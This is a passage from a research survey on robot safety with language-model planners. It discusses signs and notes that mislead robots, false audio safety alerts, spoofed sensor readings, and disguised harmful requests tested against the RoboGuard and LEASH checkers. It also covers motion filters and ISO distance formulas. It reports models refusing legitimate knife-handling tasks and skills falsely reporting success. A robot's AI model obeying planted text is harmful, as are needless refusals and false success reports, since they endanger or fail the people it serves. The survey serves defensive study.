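Training on both kinds of question made the model resistant to misleading text while preserving its ability to read. In the two models whose parts were trained separately, training only the language part worked nearly as well as training the whole model, but training only the vision part did not. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies in deciding what to do with text rather than in seeing it. However, in this test it is clear from the question whether the text matters, whereas an order to put a toy in a box gives no hint that there may be a note about wet paint.

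### Letting text add caution but never permission

Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that a robot should keep track of where each piece of information came from and which actions that source may influence. A simple version of this is a caution-only rule, under which text in the scene may make a robot more careful but never less. If A is the set of actions that the owner's order and the developer's rules allow, and A(t) is the set allowed after the robot has read text t, the rule is

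A(t) ⊆ A for every t

Text the robot sees can remove options but can't add any. A "do not enter" sign can keep the robot out of a room, but a "please enter" sign can't let it into a room its owner has closed.

The rule needs to be in ordinary program code, because a model that misreads a sign may also ignore an instruction about signs. The program could get two plans from the planner, one based on an image with all text masked and one based on the full image. If the plans agree, the robot goes ahead. If the text only makes the robot slow down, stop or ask, the robot follows the plan based on the full image. The program treats any other difference as an attempt to redirect the robot, and the robot asks its owner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also recommends keeping trusted limits separate from untrusted content. It says that one policy has to cover every way the robot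 can be made to act, since a verbal refusal doesn't prevent a movement that the robot's code can still start.

None of the studies above tested this rule, but their cases show roughly how it would work. A sign reading "safe to land" could not make a drone choose a roof with people on it, because the people are still visible when the text is masked. Nor could a sign make a car drive on when another vehicle blocks its path. At the cliff, "turn right" could not authorise leaving the road. At the roadblock, the sign would make the car stop and look for another route, which may well be the one on the right.

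In the sorting task, masking prevented every wrong placement, so the rule would have too. But the robot would have to stop and ask whenever a note had changed the plan. With GPT-4o, the robot would ask a needless question in about 27% of the trials with a misleading note.

Restrictive text can still divert a robot if the robot responds by moving on to its next option. With three baskets, an attacker can steer the robot to one by putting false "do not use" notes on the other two. In the sorting study, a note that ruled out the correct basket succeeded in 67% of trials on average across the three models. The answer format made this worse because it required the models to name a basket and gave them no way to stop or ask. A stricter version of the rule would let text slow the robot, stop it or prompt a question, but not send it to a different basket.

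The rule also rejects some genuine, useful text. For example, a robot couldn't rely on the words "microwave safe" on a bowl and would have to ask. The rule doesn't help with text that identifies things, either. If the owner asks for the painkillers and someone has swapped the labels, the robot could fetch the wrong bottle without violating any restriction.

### False alarms

A caution-only rule does little to prevent attackers from stopping the robot with false warnings. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested this attack by giving four VLMs the view of a simulated household robot, an order, and a transcript from its microphone that contained a short false safety alert. The five most effective alerts stopped the robot in an average of 67.6% of trials.

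Steinberg and Gal then tried prompts designed to prevent this. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced the average to 11.7%, but the models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Even when the robot didn't stop, it often failed to continue its task. With the same prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it acknowledged the alert instead of taking the next step. They conclude that no prompt they tested preserved both safety and availability.

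For most household jobs, a false stop is better than a missed warning. If someone sticks a "wet paint" note on a dry table, the owner loses half a minute answering a question, and the robot can remember the answer for that note. Frequent false alarms are more harmful because they cause approval fatigue. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if the robot is carrying urgent medicine.

### Checking a sign against something else

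A robot could avoid many false stops if it had independent evidence about whether a sign was genuine.

The most obvious way to check a warning is to compare it with data from other sensors. Steinberg and Gal found that false alerts rarely stopped the robot when a camera could check for the hazard. Across all models and prompts combined, a false report of a spill stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a false report of a fault inside a motor. Telling the models to check audio against the camera lowered the average rate of false stops from 67.6% to 30.6%, but it was unreliable and raised one model's rate from 45% to 71%. A dedicated check outside the model, such as a temperature reading from the motor, should be more dependable, though Steinberg and Gal didn't test one.

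The confirmation has to come from a separate source. In the same tests, models treated two alerts as confirming each other, although both came through the same microphone. Sensor data can also be false. Dorzhiev inserted invented obstacle readings into a robot's description of its surroundings, and every variant of this attack succeeded every time against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model he tested. A robot also can't confirm some genuine warnings by looking, since wet and dry paint can look the same.

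Maps can help a car check permanent signs. According to *Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2024), modern cars take the speed limit from GPS, cameras or both, so some already have two sources to compare. The paper tested in a laboratory how well factory-fitted systems recognise signs, but not whether a map exposes a false one. A map also won't show a roadblock set up that morning, so a car that trusted only mapped signs would ignore a "turn right" sign it needed to follow there. It would be safer to let a sign relax a limit only if it matches the map, but to let unmapped signs make the car more cautious.

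Signed digital markers would show who issued a sign. The issuer signs the message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hemantharaja, Ansari and Jose (2024) patented a version for traffic signs (*System and cryptographic hardening method for traffic signal verification*). A transmitter linked to the sign sends a signed identity, which the car verifies before acting. *Encrypted Transfer of Traffic Sign Information for Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* proposes patches, invisible to people, that encode what the sign should show. If someone alters the sign, it no longer matches its patch, and the car warns the driver or takes a safe action.

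A signature proves who issued a message but not that the sign is in the right place. Someone could move a genuine "turn right" sign and its patch to the edge of a cliff, so the signed message would also need to contain a location and an expiry date. The markers must also be readable from a distance. *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) presented a proof of concept for markers that people can't see, but included only preliminary work on how well mobile robots could read them from far away.

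Digitally signed markers for robots are still mostly proposals, and they suit roads and warehouses better than homes. A neighbour's handwritten "wet paint" sign on a bench won't have a digital signature, but a robot should still keep off the bench.

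## Hard-coded limits on motion

Even when a robot has followed a false sign or misunderstood its owner, it can move only through its motors, so engineers can put a safety filter between the model and the motors. This short program checks each movement command just before the robot carries it out, and changes or blocks any command that breaks a fixed rule. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI, that checks on text can't show whether a movement respects the physical limits of the robot and its surroundings.

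### Limits on speed, force and space

The simplest rules are constants, such as a maximum speed. If a model outputs a command for 2 metres per second and the cap is 0.25, the motors receive 0.25. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, uses 0.25 metres per second as its maximum for "reduced speed". *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the standard's 2011 and 2025 editions.

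A cap on torque limits how hard a robot can push. If a joint can exert at most 10 newton-metres, a hand half a metre away can press with at most 20 newtons, about the weight of two kilograms. A moving arm can still hit harder than that because it has momentum.

Limits on space keep the robot inside a fixed region, and they need a margin at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second stops 30 centimetres past the limit, while one moving at 0.25 metres per second stops about 4 centimetres past it. A limit set 10 centimetres in front of a window therefore protects it from the slower arm but not the faster one.

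All these settings are numbers in software, so someone could change them by mistake or on purpose. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires checksums, which reveal altered settings, and protection against unauthorised changes.

Constant limits are easy to test, but they have to be set for the most dangerous situation. A robot capped at 0.25 metres per second takes at least four seconds to move one metre, even when nobody is home. A limit that depends on the distance to the nearest person would let the robot work faster when people are far away.

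### Control barrier functions

To build such a limit, engineers first define what counts as safe. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and let h(x) be a number that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative when the state is unsafe. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. If a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person and the distance between them is d metres, then h(x) = d − 0.5.

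A filter that acted only when h reached zero would act too late, because a robot at full speed can't stop on the spot. The filter therefore limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The gain α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. When h is large, the robot may approach the edge of the safe region quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not decrease. Therefore h(t) is always at least h(0) · e^(−αt), which stays positive if the robot starts inside that region. If the robot always has a command that satisfies the condition, h is called a control barrier function.

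Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter picks the one closest to what the model requested:

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here u_model is the requested movement and u is the movement sent to the motors. If the request satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

Suppose that the person stands still 0.8 metres away, the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and the gain is 2 per second. A robot approaching at speed v shrinks h at rate v, so the condition becomes

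v ≤ α · h = 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 metres per second

If the model commands a speed of 1 metre per second, the filter lowers it to the limit of 0.6, but a command of 0.4 passes unchanged. The filter restricts only movement towards the person. If the model commands 1 metre per second at an angle of 45 degrees, the robot would move at about 0.71 towards the person and 0.71 sideways. The filter lowers the speed towards the person to 0.6 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. At a distance of 0.6 metres, the limit falls to 0.2 metres per second.

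The gain matters because a robot's braking power is limited. Slowing down along this curve takes a deceleration of α² · h, which is 1.2 metres per second squared at the start of the example. With a gain of 10, the robot could approach at 3 metres per second but would then have to brake at 30 metres per second squared. If its motors can't do that, the proof no longer applies.

### When the person moves too

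If the person walks towards the robot at speed v_h, the distance shrinks at v + v_h, and the limit becomes

v ≤ α · h − v_h

In the example, if a person approaches at 0.4 metres per second, the robot can move towards them at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, the limit is −1.0, so the robot has to back away at at least 1 metre per second. An arm with a wall behind it can't back away, so no command satisfies the condition.

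Developers have to decide in advance what the filter does in that case. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), the arm brakes as hard as it can. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a research filter that instead lets the model's own command through and logs it. That may be acceptable in an experiment with a bottle, but near a person it would remove the protection when the person most needs it.

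### Keeping enough distance to stop

Industry has its own method for people who move, called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must always be far enough from a person to come to a standstill before they meet. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the formula for this protective distance from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people:

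S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated this specification and put the distance formulas in a binding annex.

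If the speeds are constant until the robot starts to brake, and it then brakes evenly over a time T_s after a reaction time T_r, the formula becomes

S_p = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + v_r · T_s / 2 + C + Z_d + Z_r

For a person at 1.6 metres per second, a robot at 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.4 seconds, the first three terms are

1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

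These numbers are realistic. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates a distance of 1.17 metres (0.85 + 0.1 + 0.22) for a robot whose stopping time the researchers had measured. The 1.6 metres per second is the standard assumption for a person's speed when no sensor measures it.

The allowances add to this distance. For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it, the allowance C is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 40 adds 208 millimetres, so the robot in the example would need about 1.3 metres. In a narrow kitchen, a person could rarely stay that far away.

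Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, so it helps to stop the robot sooner. Halving the braking time to 0.2 seconds lowers the 1.1 metres to 0.68. Another option is to slow the robot down as the person gets closer. Solving the formula for the robot's speed, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does, gives

v_max = √(v_h² + (a · T_r)² + 2a · (S − C)) − a · T_r − v_h

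where S is the current distance, a is the robot's braking rate and C now covers all the allowances. With a = 2.5 metres per second squared and no allowances, the robot may move at 1 metre per second when the person is 1.1 metres away, at 0.41 when the person is 0.5 metres away, and not at all within 16 centimetres. A person covers those 16 centimetres before the robot even begins to brake.

Simpler systems use two zones. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at normal speed when both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) instead puts a sphere around each part of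 the arm and enlarges it when the arm speeds up. This method added 11% to production time compared with never stopping for people.

Limits on motion can slow a robot's work much more when people often come close. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm moving objects near a person for just over four hours. A standard program, based on the assumption that the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, completed 41 laps of the task and reached every point on its path. A control barrier function that used the person's measured movement, and let the arm swerve within a narrow corridor, completed 789 laps but reached only 93% of the points. A version without the corridor completed 994 laps but reached only 63%, and its detours took the arm into the person's workspace.

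This efficiency depended on predicting the person correctly. In a test with a real arm, the distance sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved quickly and the arm couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues nevertheless describe the method's safety as mathematically guaranteed. They suggest a larger safety margin for such cases, which would lose some of the gain in speed.

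A protective distance is even harder to set for a walking robot. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, and that nobody has certified that stopping time. The paper therefore treats its protective distance only as an estimate for the worst case measured.

### Limiting the force of a collision

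People and robots working on the same object can't stay a metre apart. Power and force limiting allows contact, but only if it is gentle enough. The rules distinguish an impact, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, which traps it between the robot and something solid.

For an impact, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on energy becomes a limit on speed. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k and can tolerate a force F, it can absorb an energy of F²/2k. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_r, with that of the body part, m_h. Setting the two equal gives

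v_max = F / √(μ · k), with μ = m_r · m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Suppose F is 150 newtons, k is 25,000 newtons per metre, the body part has a mass of 40 kilograms and the arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. The arm may then move at up to 0.45 metres per second. If it picks up a load that raises its effective mass to 10 kilograms, the limit falls to about 0.34 metres per second, so a filter that ignores the load would let the arm move too fast.

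The permitted forces are based on tests of when people start to feel pain. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 places on the body, but many of them came from a literature survey and were only preliminary, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). For that paper, the researchers tested 112 people at 28 places, with a pendulum for impacts and a slowly advancing rod for clamping, and raised the load until it became slightly painful. Men and women had different thresholds in some places. In another study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, although few people had even minor bruises after bearing as much pain as they could. The limits may therefore allow some pain, but this study gives little reason to expect serious injuries from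 blunt contact.

All of this assumes that the robot has no sharp parts. The specification forbids sharp shapes on the robot's surface, and Behrens and colleagues tested only blunt and slightly edged ones. If the 20-newton arm from the earlier example presses on someone with a flat surface of two square centimetres, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses with the same force through a knife edge touching 0.01 square centimetres of skin, the pressure is 2,000 newtons per square centimetre. Even a slow, gentle arm can tip a cup of hot coffee over someone's lap. In a factory, engineers can assess the one tool a robot uses, but a household robot may pick up a towel, a knife and a kettle within a few minutes.

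Separation and force limits can also be combined. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) describes a robot that used a depth camera to locate individual parts of a worker's body. The robot ran at full speed when the worker was far away and slowed to a speed that met the force limits when the worker came close. It tightened screws on an engine block up to 15% faster than with a laser scanner, and up to 35% faster than when it always moved slowly. Only one person took part, and Bricher and Müller call the system a feasibility study rather than something ready for use.

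None of these rules was written for homes. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public from the first part of the standard. ISO (2025) lists a similar exclusion for the second part, which covers complete robot installations. The physics in the formulas also applies in a kitchen, but the pain limits are meant for adult workers rather than toddlers.

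### Filters around vision-language-action models

Control barrier functions need exact positions and shapes, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) works from images and words. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a system that combines the two. A vision-language model (VLM) uses the order and an image of the scene to identify the one object the robot is most likely to hit by accident. An object detector locates it, and depth measurements give its shape. AEGIS encloses the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids, uses the distance between them as h, and corrects the VLA's commands as described above, without retraining the VLA.

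Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated runs in which everyday objects stood near the target or in the way. The model π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs on its own and in 68.9% with AEGIS. With AEGIS, π0.5 also completed more tasks, 67.5% instead of 57.8%, partly because it no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target. On long tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high above the table, and that the VLA may not recover from them.

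AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle if it moves. The table shows averages over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle.

| Filter around π0.5 | Collisions | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
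| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

A run counts as a "collision" here if the obstacle shifted by more than a millimetre in total, whatever the cause. The rate was 53.85% without a filter and 13.17% with Agarwal's when counting only runs in which the robot touched the obstacle. Agarwal also repeated the test with stationary obstacles, and AEGIS had a collision rate of 30.75%, almost exactly what Hu and colleagues had found.

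The filter often prevented a collision, but the robot still didn't finish its task. With stationary obstacles, the share of runs in which the robot hit nothing but didn't finish rose from 1.5% to 21.94% when the filter covered the whole forearm. For a household robot, an unfinished task is usually better than a collision, which can cause damage the owner can't undo.

A physical robot arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without, a difference that could well be due to chance.

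Speed is one of the main advantages of such filters. Agarwal's filter takes about 2 milliseconds per command, while the VLM guard that Liu and colleagues used in EnvTrap needed about 170. Agarwal's filter can therefore check every command in an action chunk just before the arm carries it out, and correct a movement that the VLA planned before an obstacle moved.

These results provide little evidence about how well the filter would protect people, though. The obstacles moved at 5 centimetres per second, and the filter updated their position every quarter of a second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres between updates.

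### Limits that depend on meaning

The danger of a movement can depend on what the robot is carrying as well as how close it comes to other objects. A robot can carry an empty cup over a laptop but shouldn't carry a full one there, although the geometry is the same. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to work out such limits from a three-dimensional map of the room, and a control barrier function to enforce them. The researchers demonstrated the system in a real kitchen, both with a person steering the robot and with a learned control model.

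People can also state a limit themselves. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) tested a small wheeled robot that had to keep out of an area marked with caution tape, which its mapping system couldn't detect. A planner that used only the map avoided solid obstacles but entered the marked area. A planner that also received the instruction in words avoided the marked area but hit solid obstacles. Only the version with a safety filter that accounted for both the solid obstacles and the marked area avoided them all.

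Such filters need accurate information about the scene to work well. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters that accept limits in ordinary language. They reduced collisions, but collision rates in the grabbing and wiping tasks remained high when the filters had to rely on camera images instead of exact positions.

A filter that relies on a language model inherits some of the model's weaknesses. In six of 624 runs with Agarwal's filter, the VLM gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object. An attacker might be able to cause the same mistake by placing a note in the scene, although none of these experiments tested that. Fixed caps on speed and force don't have this weakness, so they are worth keeping underneath any more sophisticated filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that needs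 no separate naming step because it locates obstacles using the VLA's own attention, a record of which parts of the image influence the VLA's output.

### When the guarantee holds

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the VLM has picked the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the object and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 31.1% of their runs. To remove errors, the program discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which can cut off a real part of the object, such as the neck of a bottle.

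Sensing errors are larger for people. Bricher and Müller found that their camera could misjudge the distance of some body parts by more than half a metre when the person was six metres away. One of their four methods didn't detect the person at all in certain poses. The formula for the protective distance can allow for a known measurement error, but not for a person who isn't detected.

Better sensing would solve only part of the problem. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the filter cut the collision rate from 45.99% to 22.44%. When Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement, the rate was still 18.43%. The filter only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper does, doesn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and doesn't account for the obstacle's speed between updates. A guarantee therefore also needs a correct model of the robot.

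The robot must also be able to carry out the filter's correction. Parma and colleagues' robot arm came too close because it couldn't reverse quickly enough when the filter commanded it to. Worn brakes or a heavy load would have the same effect.

Finally, hard-coded limits only prevent dangers that someone has thought of. A filter that keeps the arm away from a lamp doesn't stop it from pulling out the book underneath it, since the robot has to touch the book to clear the desk. Limits on speed, force and distance from people also wouldn't stop a robot from emptying a watering can over a power strip, because it can do so slowly, gently and two metres from the nearest person. Some of these cases call for rules about the plan as a whole, such as never pouring water near a socket.

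## Checking plans before they are carried out

A robot arm can carry a bottle of bleach across a kitchen and pour it into somebody's drink while keeping every movement within the limits on speed, force and distance. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an arm follows a collision-free path and puts an electronic device in water. In the paper's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

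To prevent this, something has to judge a plan's consequences as well as the robot's movements. Developers can check the plan against written rules, have the planner supervise the vision-language-action model (VLA), or train the VLA to avoid harm.

### From a general rule to a checked plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present RoboGuard, a program that sits between a language-model planner and the robot. It works as follows:

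1. Before the robot goes into use, its designer writes a few general rules, such as "do not harm others", and lists the actions the robot can take.
2. As the robot works, it builds a map of places and objects. The map records which places connect and from where the robot can reach each object.
3. A language model applies each rule to the current map, reasoning step by step, and writes the results as constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. This model never receives the user's words.
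4. An ordinary program turns the proposed plan into a list of actions and checks the list against the constraints.

In this logic, G means "always", F means "eventually" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the map of a kitchen contains a bottle of bleach and a drinking glass. From the rule against harming others, the language model could derive

G ¬pour(bleach, glass)

which forbids the robot ever to pour the bleach into the glass. If the plan is to go to the counter, pick up the bleach and pour it into the glass, the program goes through these actions one at a time. The first two break no constraint. The third does, so the plan fails. A plan to pour the bleach into a bucket would pass.

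Constraints can also concern order. To stop a robot from blocking an exit, the model can write

G(goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit))

so that whenever the robot goes to the exit, it must later go somewhere else. The formula sets no deadline, however. A robot that stood in the doorway for an hour and then left would satisfy it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that another formal language may be needed where the robot's dynamics matter.

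RoboGuard is described as following the user's plan as closely as safety allows, but its published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or returns only the safety constraints. If one step in a ten-step plan is harmful, the system still needs a way to carry out the nine harmless ones.

### What RoboGuard stopped

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner for a wheeled robot, on simulated maps of offices and an office park. They ran 210 trials per attack, using seven kinds of harmful request, each in ten wordings and on three types of map. The attacks disguised the requests so that the planner would accept them. In some tests, a program kept rewording the request in response to RoboGuard's decisions.

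The planner complied with undisguised requests in 1.3% of trials even without RoboGuard. With the most effective disguise it complied in 92.3%, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. The rate with RoboGuard was 5.2% when the attacking program could see the map and RoboGuard's constraints. On a physical robot, the attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never in 35 attempts with it, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

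RoboGuard also allowed all the safe tasks, but these were simple jobs, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. They are weak evidence about how often it would block a robot that has a good reason to carry a knife.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the constraints, but the plan could still be harmful if the language model left out a constraint. They trace the remaining failures to the step where the model writes the constraints. In some trials, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the success rate of attacks in the office-building tests from 12.8% to 4.3%.

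The constraints also depend on the map. In one physical test, the robot had orders to run into a person, but its map was empty. RoboGuard let it start exploring and added a constraint once a person appeared on the map, which was soon enough in this case. But if somebody has put bleach in a water bottle, the map will probably list a water bottle, and nothing in that entry will lead RoboGuard to forbid pouring from it.

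### Rules in ordinary language

Many developers leave out the logic and put the rules straight into the model's prompt, as a list sometimes called a robot constitution. The rules can be precise. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), one rule for a humanoid's planner limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away.

Zhu and colleagues' LEASH system gives the same rules to its planner and to a separate checking model. The checking model receives the current camera images and rates safety from 0 to 1, and the software blocks anything that doesn't score above a threshold. LEASH checks the instruction before planning starts and each action before the robot begins it. It also checks just before the robot opens its gripper or pours. In one task, a laptop stood between a cup of water and its coaster. The checking model rejected a path over the laptop,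 the planner proposed a detour, and the checking model approved letting go of the cup above the coaster.

Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on RoboRisk, their own set of tasks. The table shows the results for 92 simulated tasks, each run three times. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and "safe success" includes correctly refusing a harmful order.

| Planner | Harm, no LEASH | Harm, with LEASH | Safe success, no LEASH | Safe success, with LEASH |
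|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0.00% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |

On a physical arm, Astra, Sol, Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each caused harm in two to five of 13 tasks without LEASH and in none with it. Zero harmful runs out of 13 is still consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in five runs with LEASH, down from ten without it, partly because it moved the arm unsteadily.

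With LEASH, the four better models all failed at the same two physical tasks: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They mostly declined or never started, although Astra and Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. Refusing to hand over a knife avoids the danger of doing so, but it makes a robot much less useful for cooking.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks. LEASH also put the safety rules in the planner's prompt, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules alone, because of the cost. In simulation, the check on orders stopped about half of the harmful ones, and Astra and Sol refused the rest themselves. More than 99.9% of the actions that the checker approved for these two planners were safe, but the planners probably proposed few unsafe actions, so this is weak evidence that the checker works well. When weaker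 planners proposed more unsafe actions, the checker approved some of them.

Checking can be slow. GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks, which adds over three minutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a faster model that only outputs scores, which lengthened the average run for Astra and Sol by four seconds, from 245 to 249. But Luna had an advantage as a checker. With Luna checking, Astra's rate of safe success was 88.41% instead of 80.80%, and Astra caused no harm either way. A model that controls an arm badly can evidently still judge another model's plans well.

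### A planner that supervises the movement model

In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, the planner does some of the checking itself. It can refuse to call the VLA, or it can call a stop function instead. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, tests how well a planner does this.

According to Parada, ASIMOV-Agentic measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks a human for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it tests whether the planner monitors the robot's surroundings. For example, if someone tells a robot that can lift 5 kilograms to take a 12-kilogram pot of soup off the stove, the planner should decline before the arm tips the pot over. If there are two pots and it can't tell which one the person means, it should ask.

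Google DeepMind built the model, designed the benchmark and ran the tests. The text of its two announcements includes no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refers readers to a separate safety report for details. The company bases its claim that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is its safest robotics model on other tests.

*ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model but doesn't certify the whole robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site. This criticism also supports the case for *ARC*'s own scheme, which is meant to fill these gaps. Still, a robot with worn brakes could be dangerous even if its planner refuses every unsafe call.

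A planner that supervises through calls also has little control over what happens during each one. "Pick up the cup" is a harmless call, but the VLA may knock over a glass on the way. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, warn that a skill can report success when it has failed, for instance when the gripper has missed the cup. They want the planner to use new observations to verify each result. If the planner cancels a movement, they also want the software to send no conflicting command until it has confirmed that the robot has stopped.

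Timing errors are a problem when the planner has to stop the robot for a person. ER 2's timing of events is off by nearly a second on average, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its robotics models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Lan and colleagues propose a separate, fast monitor that can slow or stop the robot without waiting for the planner. Near people, a robot also needs a certified stop function that doesn't depend on the planner.

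### Training caution into the movement model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, train the VLA itself to be safer. They define what counts as unsafe, look for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, and then use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error, with a limit on the cost of safety violations. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, write the standard form of this objective as

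maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ · c(sₜ)] ≤ d

where r is the reward for progress on the task, c is the cost of being in an unsafe state, d is the limit, and E is the average over many runs. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. In practice, the training program charges a price λ for violations, so the model earns r − λc at each step. The program raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d.

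On long tasks in which a mobile robot handles objects, SafeVLA cut the total cost of violations by 83.58% compared with the best earlier method. Task success also rose by 3.85%, so the robot didn't become safer simply by doing less.

A limit on average cost can allow rare, severe injuries. Suppose that scraping a table costs 1, crushing someone's finger costs 100, and the limit d is 1. Ignoring γ, a robot meets the limit if it scrapes the table once in every run, or if it works perfectly 99 times and crushes a finger the hundredth time. If the designer raises the cost of a crushed finger to 10,000, the limit still allows one crushed finger in every 10,000 runs. The factor γ can weaken the limit further. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 300 counts for about 5% of its full cost.

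Hu and colleagues, who developed the AEGIS filter, object that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective. After training, nothing compares the robot's next movement with d. They argue that a robot also needs explicit limits while it is running.

Tayal and Nambi try to improve the training instead. They replace the average with the worst moment of a run:

V(s) = max over π of minₜ γᵗ · ℓ(sₜ)

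Here ℓ is the safety margin, which is negative when the robot is in an unsafe state, and π is the policy the robot follows from state s. Suppose the margins are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 metres in one run, and 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1 in another. The second run has the higher average, but its lowest margin is negative, which means a collision. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid an eventual violation, whichever policy it follows.

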